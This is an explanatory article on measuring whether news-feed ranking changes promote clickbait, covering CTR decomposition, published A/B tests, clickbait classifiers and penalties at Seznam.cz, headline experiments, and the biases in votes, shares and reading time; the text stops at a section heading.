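Some writers on social media think ranking matters mainly through its effect on what people produce. Munger argues in the newsletter *Never Met a Science* that audience feedback affects producers far more than feeds affect individual users. He describes producers as either addicted to the feedback or media companies chasing the numbers that platforms give them. Clementson's 2026 commentary, *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the stock of messages available to everyone gradually changes. Clementson thinks this explains how experiments can find mixed effects on people's opinions while the information around them gets worse.

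Munger's and Clementson's pieces are both opinion, and neither measures how much the supply has changed. But they are right that an A/B test misses such a change, because the same publishers write for both groups of readers. If a new ranking encourages more clickbait, the control group sees the extra clickbait too. To detect the change, a site would have to apply different rankings to separate sets of publishers, or in separate countries, and compare what publishers then produced.

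## How can a site tell whether clickbait produced the extra clicks?

An A/B test's logs record which existing articles drew the extra clicks, though the test can't show how publishers will respond to a new ranking. LessWrong's staff looked through the titles their recommender favoured and thought many of them were clickbait. A site can check this kind of impression by counting, and then by having people judge the articles without knowing which feed chose them.

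### Which items gained and which lost

The site first lists what it showed to each arm of the test, meaning the group that got the old feed and the group that got the new one. For each arm, it calculates every item's share of impressions by dividing the item's impressions by the arm's total. Raw counts would mislead because the arms may differ in size, as LessWrong's did, and readers in one arm may scroll further than readers in the other.

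The site then subtracts each item's old share from its new share and sorts the items by the difference, with those the new feed promoted at the top and those it pushed out at the bottom. The site needs to read both ends of the list, because a lurid story may well leave readers worse off if it replaces a useful report, but not if it replaces another lurid story.

### Splitting the change in CTR

The next job is to work out how much of the change in CTR comes from showing different items. An arm's CTR is the sum, over all its items, of each item's share of impressions (s) times its own CTR (c). The difference between the two arms therefore splits exactly into two parts:

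change in CTR = Σ (s_new − s_old) × c_old + Σ s_new × (c_new − c_old)

The first sum is the composition effect, the part that comes from showing different items. The second is the within-item effect, the part that comes from people clicking more or less often on the same items. The table applies the formula to an invented four-item feed.

| Item | Share of impressions, old → new | CTR, old → new | Composition (points) | Within-item (points) |
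|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You won't believe what the mayor did next" | 20% → 25% | 8% → 8% | +0.4 | 0 |
| "Rents rise fastest in the east of the city" | 30% → 30% | 4% → 5% | 0 | +0.3 |
| "Council elects new deputy leader" | 20% → 20% | 3% → 3% | 0 | 0 |
| "Harbour bridge to close until Monday" | 30% → 25% | 2% → 2% | −0.1 | 0 |
| Whole feed | 100% | 4.0% → 4.6% | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The click-through rate has risen by 15%. Half of the rise comes from showing the story about the mayor more often and the one about the bridge closure less often, and the other half comes from more people clicking on the story about rents.

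The bridge closure's contribution is negative in the table, although showing it less helped raise the feed's CTR. To measure each item's contribution, the site can subtract the old average of 4% from the item's old CTR before multiplying. The mayor's story then contributes +0.2 points and the bridge +0.1, and the total stays the same. So a third of the composition effect comes from showing the bridge headline less, and many readers may have been glad to see that headline without clicking on it.

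Clickbait usually produces a composition effect, because the feed shows everyone more of the headlines that few people can resist. Better matching usually produces a within-item effect, because a story about rents, for example, reaches more renters. But each effect can have other causes. A feed that finds excellent, popular articles also produces a composition effect, and an item's own CTR can rise because the feed moved it up the page or found the readers most susceptible to its headline. Comparing items at the same position removes the effect of page position.

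An item shown in only one arm has no CTR in the other. Analysts usually assume that its CTR would have been the same, so the formula counts the item's whole effect as composition. Most items also have too few clicks for a reliable CTR. Grouping them by subject or age helps, but a shift from dull to lurid headlines within a group will then count as a within-group effect rather than composition. To get a margin of error, the site should resample whole users rather than single impressions, since one heavy reader can account for hundreds of clicks.

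### A rise in CTR with hardly any extra clicks

Published tests rarely include figures for each item, but some report enough to narrow down the possible explanations for extra clicks. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Aftenposten, Norway's leading national newspaper, that covered about 58,000 paying subscribers on mobile phones for 34 days from 30 November 2023.

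In both arms, editors placed the first four articles and a few others by hand, and an algorithm ranked the rest. The old algorithm used an article's popularity, recency and recent CTR. The new one gave 20% of the weight to a fourth score, which used the past 21 days of clicks to estimate how well the article suited the individual reader. The analysis excluded the editors' choices, so the test compared only the two algorithms.

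| Measure | Old ranking | Personalised ranking | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR | 52.4% | 60.1% | +14.6% |
| Impressions per reader | 22.5 | 19.8 | −11.7% |
| Clicks per reader | 11.8 | 11.9 | +1.2% |
| Cancelled clicks | 1.5% | 1.5% | none |
| Time on an article after a click | 103.4 seconds | 105.1 seconds | +1.7% |

Readers clicked barely more often than before. About nine-tenths of the rise in CTR came from readers seeing fewer articles. Holzleitner and colleagues take this to mean that people found what they wanted with less scrolling. Readers may instead have lost interest sooner, but that would probably have reduced clicks too. The most active readers changed the most, with 19% fewer impressions a day and a 21% higher CTR. The log probably counts impressions more sparingly than most feeds do, since readers clicked on over half of them.

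The main gainers were the weekend magazine, which rose from fifth to third in impressions, and debate, which rose from eighth to sixth. Local news from Oslo fell from third to eighth. Under the old ranking, Oslo was third in impressions but only ninth in clicks, so its articles drew fewer clicks per showing than those of most other large sections. Some of its headlines may have resembled the bridge closure. Replacing Oslo articles with average ones would raise CTR even if the new ranking served readers' tastes no better. This part of the lift is a composition effect, but nobody can calculate its size because Holzleitner and colleagues give only the order of the sections.

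Other figures are also evidence against clickbait. Readers of the personalised version saw 245 different articles a day between them, compared with 142 under the old ranking, and the most popular articles' share of clicks fell from 87.6% to 84.0%. A feed that relied on a few irresistible headlines would probably have shown fewer articles, with a larger share of clicks going to the most popular ones. Holzleitner and colleagues also report a 16% fall in the average popularity of recommended articles, most of which reflects the drop in impressions, because they measure popularity as impressions per article.

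The steady rate of cancelled clicks does not rule out clickbait, although they conclude that it does. A click counts as cancelled if the reader leaves within five seconds or scrolls through less than a tenth of the article, and some clickbait keeps people reading past those limits.

### Did the rest of the page lose clicks?

A recommendation box can raise its own CTR by drawing attention away from the rest of the page. To check for this, a site compares clicks per user in each part of the page, then on the page as a whole.

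Google News's first personalised recommendations, which Das and colleagues described in 2007, had a CTR 38% higher on average than a list of recently popular stories. The popular list did better only occasionally, on certain celebrity stories. But the system was slow to pick up new stories, and it often offered entertainment news to people who had never read any. *Personalized News Recommendation Based on Click Behavior* (Liu, Pedersen and Dolan, 2010) describes its successor, which built a profile of each reader's interests from past clicks and combined it with the first system.

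Google compared the two systems in an A/B test with 10,000 users over 34 days. According to Holzleitner and colleagues, who review the earlier tests, CTR rose by 30% in the recommended section but didn't rise for the homepage as a whole. The recommendations had apparently drawn their extra clicks away from other sections. CTR in the recommended section alone would have suggested a large gain in reading. Still, people in the test group visited the site 14% more often, so each may have read more in total.

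Researchers reported CTR gains of up to 37% in tests at Forbes.com and up to 35% at swissinfo.ch. Both sites put their recommendations in a separate box, and the swissinfo.ch researchers found that moving the box could substantially change its CTR. A gain measured this way can therefore depend as much on the layout as on the recommendations.

### An algorithm against an editor

Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2021), in *The Editor and the Algorithm*, avoided the problem by changing only the fourth slot in the main list of articles on a news homepage. They ran the test from December 2017 to May 2018 on a German site with over 20 million monthly visitors. On a random set of visits, an algorithm modelled on Google's second system filled the slot, and on the rest the editor's choice stayed there. The algorithm picked from the roughly 80 articles already on the homepage, based on which category the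 reader seemed most likely to click on, and its median pick moved up ten places.

The result depends on which visits are compared. Across all visits, the slot got 1.1% fewer clicks when the algorithm filled it. When each reader's visits are compared only with that reader's other visits, the slot got about 4% more. The second comparison leaves out people who came only once, who made up about a fifth of the sample and about whom the algorithm knew nothing. Claussen and colleagues emphasise the 4%, but the comparison of all visits is more relevant to a site deciding whether to give the slot to the algorithm on every visit.

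The editor did better with readers who had visited only a few times. The algorithm pulled ahead after about five visits, and by 50 visits its picks drew 18.5% more clicks than the editor's. When a programming error cut off fresh personal data for six days, the algorithm fell 11% behind the editor. The editor also did better on days with surprising news, such as twists in Germany's coalition talks or an Olympic gold medal.

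The algorithm's advantage appeared only once it had a history for the reader, which is some evidence against clickbait, since a clickbait headline should also work on first-time visitors. The algorithm chose articles by subject, without using how the headline was written, so it probably didn't learn which readers fall for which tricks.

*The Editor vs. the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that slot 4 didn't take clicks from the other slots. Clicks on the other slots rose by about 1%, as did total clicks. The rise in the total is surprisingly large, because slot 4 gets only about 3% of the site's clicks, so a 4% rise there adds only about 0.1% to the total. Nearly all the rest must have come from slots where the order of articles had barely changed. Claussen and colleagues think that a good fourth article encourages people to carry on reading.

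Peukert, Sen and Claussen don't list the articles that gained clicks, but they show that each reader's clicks became concentrated in fewer subjects. People who had read a lot of politics before the test read proportionally more of it when the algorithm filled the slot. In the published version, *The Editor and the Algorithm* (2024), they calculate that the best combination of editor and algorithm could raise clicks by up to 13%.

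### Judging the items without knowing the arm

Click counts can show which headlines gained clicks, but somebody still has to decide whether those headlines are clickbait. The people who built the feed, at LessWrong for example, aren't independent judges, so it's better to have raters decide without knowing which arm of the experiment an item comes from.

The site might draw 200 items from the list of gainers and 200 from the list of losers, giving items with larger changes in impressions a higher chance of selection. It would then shuffle them and remove anything that reveals the arm, such as position, CTR and votes. Age can also reveal the arm. At LessWrong, nearly all the old posts came from the recommender, so raters there would have to compare posts of similar age.

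Raters first see only the headline and picture and write down what they expect from the article. Then they read it and say whether it meets those expectations. Both steps are needed because a lurid headline alone doesn't make an item clickbait. At least two people should rate each item, and if they seldom agree, a difference between the two lists doesn't mean much.

The site also needs to scale the result by how much of the feed changed. Suppose the raters call 30% of the gaining items clickbait and 12% of the losing ones, and the new feed moved 20% of all impressions from losers to gainers. Clickbait's share of the feed has then risen by 0.20 × (30 − 12) = 3.6 percentage points. Most readers may notice little change even if the two lists look very different.

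Iizuka and colleagues did something similar in 2021 at Japan's most popular news app, as Holzleitner and colleagues recount. Experts, helped by some simple rules, sorted the articles by quality. Low-quality articles often had a high CTR, but fewer people read them to the end. An A/B test limited one group's recommendations to the high-quality articles, and the ads between articles attracted more clicks and led to more sales in that group.

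### Scoring headlines with a classifier

Raters can get through a few hundred items, but a feed may carry thousands of new ones a day. To score them all, a site can train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. People label a large number of headlines as clickbait or not, and training adjusts the model until its scores match those labels as closely as possible. The site then tests the model on labelled headlines that weren't used in training.

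Blahut and colleagues use a model of this kind at Seznam.cz. It resembles BERT, a language model that converts text into numbers that other software can use. It reads only the title and scores it from 0 (no clickbait) to 1 (clickbait). A site can use these scores in the decomposition by grouping items into score bands, then calculating how much of a rise in CTR came from showing more items in the top band.

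Such a score can go wrong in several ways. A model that reads only titles will flag decent articles with lurid headlines and pass sober headlines that misdescribe the story. If the labellers found most of their clickbait in celebrity news, the model may learn to mark down celebrity news. Seznam.cz kept its model fixed throughout its tests, which makes the results comparable, but a fixed model gradually becomes easier to evade as publishers change their style.

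Even a fairly accurate classifier can wrongly flag many headlines if clickbait is uncommon. Suppose 10% of headlines are clickbait, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 headlines, it flags 90 that are clickbait and 90 that aren't, so half of the items the feed marks down would be marked down by mistake. Blahut and colleagues don't report error rates for their model.

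### Marking clickbait down at Seznam.cz

A site can also measure clickbait's contribution by removing some of it and seeing how many clicks disappear. Seznam.cz tried four ways of doing this in live A/B tests, which Blahut and colleagues reported in 2025.

The simplest left the recommender alone and multiplied each item's ranking score by a factor that depends on its clickbait score k:

factor = (1 − w) + w / (1 + (d/(1 − d))^(1 − 2(k − h)/(l − h)))

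The settings were w = 0.6, d = 0.03, h = 0.1 and l = 0.5. The factor starts to fall at a clickbait score of about h and levels off at about l, and w sets the largest possible cut.

| Clickbait score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

An article with a score of 0.5 or more therefore needs roughly two and a half times the original ranking score of a clean article to rank equally.

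The second method, a "shallow tower", adds a small side branch to the prediction model. During training, the branch receives the clickbait score and learns how much clickbait titles raise clicks, so the main part of the model doesn't have to. When the feed ranks items, engineers set every item's clickbait score to zero. The model then predicts how each item would do if clickbait gave it no advantage.

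The third method trains the model on an auxiliary task as well as its usual task of predicting readers' behaviour. The auxiliary task is based on log((1 − k)/k) × (2 × predicted CTR − 1), which favours high predictions for clean titles and low ones for clickbait. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, and engineers choose how much weight the auxiliary task gets. But the model still learns only from items that readers have already encountered.

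Reinforcement learning, the fourth method, avoids that limit. The system samples articles from the whole catalogue and adjusts the model towards predictions that receive a high reward under the same clickbait formula. A penalty keeps the adjusted model close to a frozen copy of the original. The idea came from how AI companies train language models on human preferences.

All the changes in the table are relative to the ordinary feed. A lower bounce rate is an improvement.

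| Measure | Multiplied score | Shallow tower | Auxiliary task | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions, no clickbait | +32.9% | +3.3% | +47.5% | +55.0% |
| Impressions, light clickbait | −20.1% | −3.4% | −35.9% | −37.3% |
| Impressions, heavy clickbait | −77.9% | −12.1% | −81.4% | −43.5% |
| CTR | −4.2% | +0.9% | −22.0% | −27.6% |
| Clicks | −2.9% | −0.6% | −14.7% | −14.6% |
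| Time spent | −1.5% | +0.8% | +2.2% | −3.2% |
| Bounce rate | −3.3% | −0.3% | −13.1% | −6.1% |

At Seznam.cz, multiplying the scores removed over three-quarters of heavy clickbait impressions and reduced clicks by only 2.9%. Heavy clickbait may have had a high CTR, but people clicked on other items nearly as often once most of it was gone, so it can't have added many clicks to the feed's total.

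The auxiliary task removed only slightly more heavy clickbait but lost five times as many clicks. Reinforcement learning lost just as many clicks while removing far less heavy clickbait. Removing heavy clickbait therefore can't explain most of the clicks these two methods lost. The cuts in light clickbait may explain some of them, and the rest probably came from less accurate click predictions.

The auxiliary task is still the most interesting of the four. People clicked 14.7% less but spent 2.2% more time on what they opened, or about 20% more time per click. They also saw about 9% more items, judging by the changes in clicks and CTR. They may have skipped a lot of headlines before finding something good to read, or they may have had to look harder for anything they wanted. We can't tell which from time spent, and Seznam.cz didn't survey its readers.

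Blahut and colleagues prefer the multiplied score because it loses few clicks, is easy to adjust and works with any recommender. That seems a sensible choice for a site in their position, but the evidence has gaps. They don't say how long the tests lasted, so the effects may have grown or faded later. They also give no margins of error, and the shallow tower's changes in clicks, time and bounce rate, all under 1%, may be due to chance. The impression figures also use the same classifier as the penalties. The 77.9% fall means that the feed showed far fewer titles with high scores, but any clickbait the classifier misses would have escaped both the penalty and the count.

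### Changing the headline and keeping the article

The methods described so far compare different articles, which makes it hard to separate the effect of a headline on clicks from the appeal of its subject. A site can separate them with a headline experiment, in which it gives one article several headlines and shows each one to a random group of readers. Because the article is the same for everyone, it can't explain a difference in clicks.

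Upworthy, an American media site famous for such experiments, ran more than 32,000 of them between 2013 and 2015. Researchers published the full archive in 2021. *Negativity drives online news consumption*, a 2023 study, used 22,743 of the tests and found that negative words in a headline made people more likely to open the article and positive words made them less likely. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that longer headlines, words for negative emotions, and pronouns like "I", "she" and "they" raised CTR, while "we" lowered it.

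Wording alone can evidently bring in clicks without improving the article. But a negative headline isn't necessarily clickbait. "Two die in factory fire", for example, withholds and exaggerates nothing. Upworthy's readers had also chosen a site known for emotional headlines. Some of the tests varied the pictures too, so the Upworthy Research Archive's *Asking Questions with the Upworthy Archive* warns researchers that not all the headlines are comparable.

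A scholar later noticed that some of the groups in Upworthy's tests differed in size more than they should in a fair test that splits readers equally. Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, traced the problem to tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014. The most likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of a page to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everybody the page with one headline until that copy expired, then done the same with the next, so the headline readers saw would have depended on when they visited.

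*Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive* reports that 7,004 tests, or 22%, may be affected. According to Matias, the teams behind the two headline studies repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests and got nearly identical results. This is reassuring about the findings, but it also shows that a site can run thousands of faulty tests without noticing. Counting the users in each arm would have revealed the problem. If a site assigns users to two arms with equal probability and gets 10,000 in one and 10,600 in the other, something is almost certainly wrong, because chance produces a gap that large less than once in 10,000 tests.

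A site that suspects its new feed of promoting clickbait can run headline experiments on the articles the feed promoted. It writes a plain headline for each article, shows it to a random half of readers, and shows the original to the rest, keeping the article in the same position for both groups. If 8% of readers click on "You won't believe what the mayor did next" and 5% click on "Mayor cancels tram contract", the original wording was responsible for three-eighths of the original headline's clicks. If both headlines get 8%, readers clicked because they wanted to read about the mayor.

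## Do votes, likes and reading time show what readers endorse?

A headline experiment can show why people opened an article, but not whether they were glad they did. Where readers can vote, a site can check this by comparing votes with clicks. LessWrong's team planned to do this but came to distrust votes, because they were rare and were no lower on posts that looked like clickbait. Votes, like likes on social networks, can still be useful evidence if a site knows what distorts them.

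### Votes per impression and votes per click

Suppose a feed shows each of two items 1,000 times.

| Item | Clicks | Upvotes | CTR | Votes per impression | Votes per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 6 | 12% | 0.6% | 5% |
| B | 50 | 4 | 5% | 0.4% | 8% |

A gets more votes per impression, but B gets more votes per click. If only people who open an item vote on it, votes per impression equals the CTR multiplied by votes per click, which is 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.006 for A and 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004 for B. A therefore leads on votes per impression because of its higher CTR.

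Votes per click shows how often an item pleases the people who open it, so it is the better measure for a site that suspects its headlines oversell. Votes per impression shows how much approval an item gets relative to how often the feed displays it. This matters more when the site has one slot to fill, because even a superb article does readers little good if nobody opens it.

Neither ratio accounts for the harm done by a bad click. A got two more upvotes than B, but also 68 more clicks that didn't lead to an upvote. A is the better item to show if those extra clicks came from contented people who never vote, but B is probably better if they came from people who felt tricked.

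Votes per click can also fall when an item reaches more people. A and B could be the same article under two headlines. The plain headline attracts 50 keen readers, four of whom vote for the article. The broader one attracts the same 50 and another 70 casual readers, two of whom vote for it. The keen readers are as happy as before and two more people liked the article enough to vote, yet votes per click has dropped from 8% to 5%. It helps to calculate votes per *extra* click as well, here 2 in 70, or 2.9%. This shows that the extra readers voted less often, but not whether they felt cheated or were just less interested.

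The people who vote on an article have also chosen to open it, and people tend to like what they choose. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* describes a test in which researchers asked 66 students to rate a music CD picked at random from Amazon. The students' ratings formed a bell curve, but Amazon's ratings of the same CD were clustered at five stars. The researchers thought the ratings differed because Amazon's customers had chosen the CD themselves. Sinan Aral, who wrote the article, points out that Amazon's customers could also see earlier ratings, while the students couldn't. Either way, a high score from people who chose an item is weak evidence that others would like it.

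### Voting and sharing without opening

Both ratios become harder to interpret if people vote on things they haven't opened. This is common on Reddit, where users post links and vote on them. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) used a browser extension to log the clicks, page loads and votes of 309 registered Reddit users between August 2015 and July 2016. These users voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of them (30,421) they had opened neither the content nor the comments. Almost a third of the voters opened either one first for less than 20% of their votes, and only about 17% did so for at least 80%.

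The users volunteered for the study, so they may not be typical. Some may have read the article elsewhere, or on a phone that the extension didn't cover. Some posts, such as a joke that fits in the title, can also be judged without a click. But the figure is large enough that a site shouldn't assume voters have read what they vote on.

If the same proportion held for item A, fewer than two of its six upvotes would have come from people who opened it, and its true votes per click would be about 1.4% instead of 5%. A site that keeps its own logs can easily fix this by counting a vote only if the same reader opened the item first. It can report the other votes separately, as votes on the headline. Those votes have some value, since a reader may be glad to have seen a headline, but they can't show whether the article matched what the headline led readers to expect.

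Sharing takes more commitment than voting, because the sharer's friends can see it, but people also often share links without opening them. S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of shares, the person hadn't clicked the link first, according to Penn State, where Sundar works. People shared without clicking more often when the content was political than when it was neutral, and more often still when it matched their own politics. Fact-checkers had rated 2,969 of the links false, and people shared those more than 41 million times without clicking.

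Facebook adds random noise to such data to protect privacy. The researchers therefore concentrated on links with over 2,395 shares, where the noise mattered less, according to *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, a release from the New Jersey Institute of Technology. Less popular links may be different. Eugene Cho Snyder, a co-author, also cautions that some people may have read an item by other means before sharing it. Still, a share, like a click, is often a reaction to a headline and a few lines of text, so a feed that adds shares to clicks may be counting the headline's appeal twice.

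### Who votes, and what a vote means

Glenski and colleagues found that about half of the Reddit users they studied voted in less than 1% of their interactions. Heavy users cast more votes, mainly because they did more of everything, so a vote total reflects their tastes more than those of people who visit once a week. Most participants also opened nothing on more than half of the pages they loaded, so a site gets very little feedback from people who mostly skim headlines.

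Low turnout needn't spoil a comparison if it is equally low for both items. Leaving aside votes from people who didn't like the item:

votes per click = share of clickers who endorse the item × chance that a satisfied reader votes

The share of endorsing readers who vote often differs between posts. Suppose 80% of the people who open an old essay endorse it, but only 4% of those vote, while 50% endorse a new post and 10% of those vote. The essay gets 3.2 votes per hundred clicks and the new post gets 5, even though a larger share of the essay's readers endorse it. LessWrong's readers rarely voted on old posts, so its planned comparison could have gone wrong in this way.

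An article's age can affect its votes within hours. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, built a model to predict how many votes articles would get in each ten-minute interval. On Hacker News, where technology stories date quickly, the model explained 51% of the variation using only the article and its position, and 63% when it also used age. On the five sections of Reddit he tested, adding age made little difference and sometimes made the predictions slightly worse. The size of the correction for age seems to depend on the site, so each site has to estimate its own.

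People can also upvote a post because they agree with it, whether or not they found it worth reading. They upvote statements of their own side's view that teach them nothing, and may withhold a vote from a good argument against it. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), a survey of members of online communities, treats upvoting as a way of expressing an opinion on subjects such as abortion rights and military spending. Participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of viewpoints that fitted the prevailing opinion in their community, but 65.4% of viewpoints that didn't, even though votes are anonymous. These figures come from what participants said they would do rather than from recorded votes. If they are accurate, votes exaggerate how much a community's members agree, and a feed that learns from votes will probably do the same.

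### How early votes affect later ones

Most sites show an item's score beside it, so later voters know what earlier ones thought. A high score might persuade them to upvote the item too. Ordinary data can't show whether this happens, because good items attract upvotes both early and late. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that finding out requires an experiment that sets the early score at random.

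In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor report a five-month experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. They gave some of 101,281 comments a single upvote, gave others a single downvote and left the rest alone. An upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Comments with the extra upvote were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10 or more, on a site where the average was 1.9.

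Downvotes had no lasting effect overall. They attracted some further downvotes, but even more people upvoted to correct a score they thought unfair. MIT News reports that herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news. With the extra upvote, the same groups of people gave a larger share of upvotes than they otherwise would have. The researchers found little sign that it had attracted voters who were already more positive.

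If a 25% boost carried over to a feed, it would raise 5 votes per hundred clicks to more than 6, which is about the difference a site would hope to detect. The boost could easily raise the votes on one side of a comparison more than the other, since an older recommended post may already display a score of 200 when a reader first sees it.

Later experiments don't all agree:

- **Reddit, 2013–14.** Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 93,019 posts and a separate set of comments, and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A downvote lowered scores by 5% on posts and 37% on comments, with no sign of the earlier study's correction.
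- **Stack Overflow, 2022.** Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, gave new questions on this site for programmers one or two anonymous upvotes. The analysis covered 22,856 questions. Those with an extra upvote got about 12 more views than the control group's average of 75, but no more votes from other users.
- **Reddit's popular feed.** *The Ranking Effect* (2025) tested whether showing numbers of upvotes and comments changed which posts people chose or how they rated them. It found no measurable effect. An extra 1,000 upvotes moved a post's perceived relevance by −0.005.

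The extra 11% in the first Reddit result may owe more to visibility than to imitation. Reddit ranks posts partly by score, so an upvote also moves a post to where more people see it, whereas Muchnik and colleagues' site ordered comments by time. The Stack Overflow test is the cleanest evidence against herding, but questions there get hardly any votes. The control group gained an average of 0.07 votes, so a 25% boost would have been less than 0.02 of a vote, about the size of the margin of error. *The Ranking Effect* measured choices and opinions instead of votes, and its estimates for choices were imprecise. Herding probably occurs on some sites and for some subjects, but it isn't safe to apply one site's estimate to another.

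A site can reduce the problem by hiding scores for a while. Reddit began letting its moderators do this for new comments in 2013. Another approach is to correct the votes afterwards, as Liu, Wang and Lee (2025) do in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*. Their model, which they applied to 120 question-and-answer communities, estimates the chance that a vote on an answer is positive:

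chance of an upvote = sigmoid(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

R is the share of positive votes the voter could already see, L is the answer's relative length and D is its position on the page. The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. q is the answer's estimated quality after accounting for these influences. The method then estimates how people would have voted if every answer had been in the same position with equal numbers of votes for and against.

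This is a sensible way to use existing logs, but it assumes that nothing except length affects both an answer's standing and the next vote. Because nobody knows the true quality of the answers, the researchers compared the corrected rankings with assessments by GPT-4o, a language model. The corrected rankings matched those assessments better than the sites' own rankings did, which is encouraging but isn't evidence about readers.

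Votes, like the ranking itself, can also affect what people contribute. In the Stack Overflow experiment, people who received an extra upvote were 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's.

### Votes still carry some information

Raw vote totals depend heavily on how many people saw the item. Stoddard compared Hacker News articles that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes, within half an hour of being posted. Those that happened to start on the first page ended with a median score of 35, while those that started on the second page ended with a median of 5. Within a page, Glenski and colleagues found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Dividing votes by impressions removes much of this distortion, though readers may give less attention to an item shown at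 the bottom of a page than to one at the top.

Stoddard estimated how many votes each article would have received if the site had shown them all to equal numbers of people, adjusting for position, age and displayed scores where he could. Articles that ranked high on this estimate usually had high actual scores too, with a correlation of 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 on Reddit. Few mediocre articles reached the very top, a better result than experiments on popularity had led him to expect.

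Stoddard defines quality as the votes an article would get under fair conditions. His result shows that votes still reflect voters' preferences even though the ranking is unfair. It doesn't show that voters have read the articles they vote on or endorse them on reflection. He also had to leave out articles that nobody noticed. During the two weeks his data covers, people submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking. Good articles among the other 3,500 had little chance to earn a vote.

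### How many clicks a comparison needs

Even with perfect voters, rare votes make for noisy comparisons. The 5% and 8% in the first table come from six votes and four, so chance could easily have reversed them. The standard formula for the number of clicks needed in each arm of a test is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which means accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size. To tell 5 votes per hundred clicks from 6:

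n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

A common correction for small counts raises this to about 8,350, so roughly 8,300 clicks in each arm is a fair target. At a CTR of 4%, that takes more than 200,000 impressions per arm. Telling 5% from 8% needs about 1,060 clicks in each arm, but telling 5% from 5.5% needs about 31,000. Few single articles on a small site will get close to these numbers, so the site has to pool votes across many articles.

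The formula also assumes that clicks are independent, but one reader may vote on everything and another on nothing. If each reader makes m clicks and votes by the same reader have correlation ρ, the required number of clicks grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The 921 people in LessWrong's test group would have needed to make about nine clicks each to reach 8,300. At nine clicks each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.8, so the test would need about 15,000 clicks from about 1,660 people.

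Votes per click can mislead even when the sample is large. Random assignment makes the users in the two arms alike, but not the people who click, because a new feed changes who opens what. A fall in votes per click may only mean that more casual readers are opening articles, as with the two headlines above. Upvotes per assigned user avoid this problem because they compare whole groups that started out alike, so a site should report them next to votes per click.

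### Reading time, scrolling and bounces

Dwell time and bounces have a big advantage over votes because nearly every click produces some evidence of what the reader did next. Bounces are most useful when an article disappoints readers immediately. If a headline promises a shocking revelation and half of the people who open the article leave within five seconds, the site has good reason to suspect clickbait. At Seznam.cz, the bounce rate fell in all four tests of penalties on clickbait.

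Some short visits give readers what they wanted. Someone who opens a story about the harbour bridge to find out when it reopens may leave happy after four seconds. Another reader may leave just as quickly after tapping the wrong headline. A long story that repeatedly delays its main revelation can hold people for minutes and still annoy them.

Article length distorts dwell time even more. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word report takes 75 seconds to read and a 2,400-word feature takes ten minutes. A reader who quits the feature a third of the way through has spent 200 seconds on it, so a feed that rewards raw time would score the abandoned feature above a finished report. The site can compare each visit with visits to articles of similar length. It should also cap the time counted for very long visits, because a page left open during lunch may look like deep interest.

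Scrolling to the end depends less on reading speed than reading time does, and it shows that the reader at least had the chance to see the whole article. It still favours short pieces, some of which fit on one screen. It also can't distinguish reading from skipping. At LessWrong, for example, people who went straight to the comments counted as readers.

Outrage is harder to correct for. A furious reader may finish an article, read the comments and write one, which looks like satisfaction in the logs. In *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 10,000 posts on Reddit's popular feed over 11 months. Posts with more recent comments stayed on the feed longer and climbed higher, which brought them more comments. A higher share of toxic or removed comments gave posts no significant additional help in staying on the feed. This is some evidence that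 the feed didn't specially favour quarrels, but comments helped a post whether people were praising it or fighting over it.

The best-known studies comparing people's behaviour after a click with their own ratings come from web search. In *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search*, Fox, Karnawat and colleagues (2005) gave people at work a browser that logged what they did and asked how satisfied they were with the pages they visited. Behaviour predicted satisfaction, most accurately when the researchers combined clicks with time spent and how the person left the page, rather than using time alone.

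Search engines often count a click as satisfied if the person stays on the page for at least 30 seconds. In *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-Level Satisfaction* (2014), Kim, Hassan and colleagues argue that a single threshold will misclassify many pages, because the time people need depends on a page's subject, length and difficulty. The problem is probably worse in a news feed, because a searcher can judge whether a page answered their question, while someone scrolling through a feed may have no aim against which to judge the time they spent reading.

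The news evidence is less direct. The Japanese news app test suggests that finishing an article provides information that clicks don't, but the quality ratings came from experts, not readers.

### A comparison that would be informative

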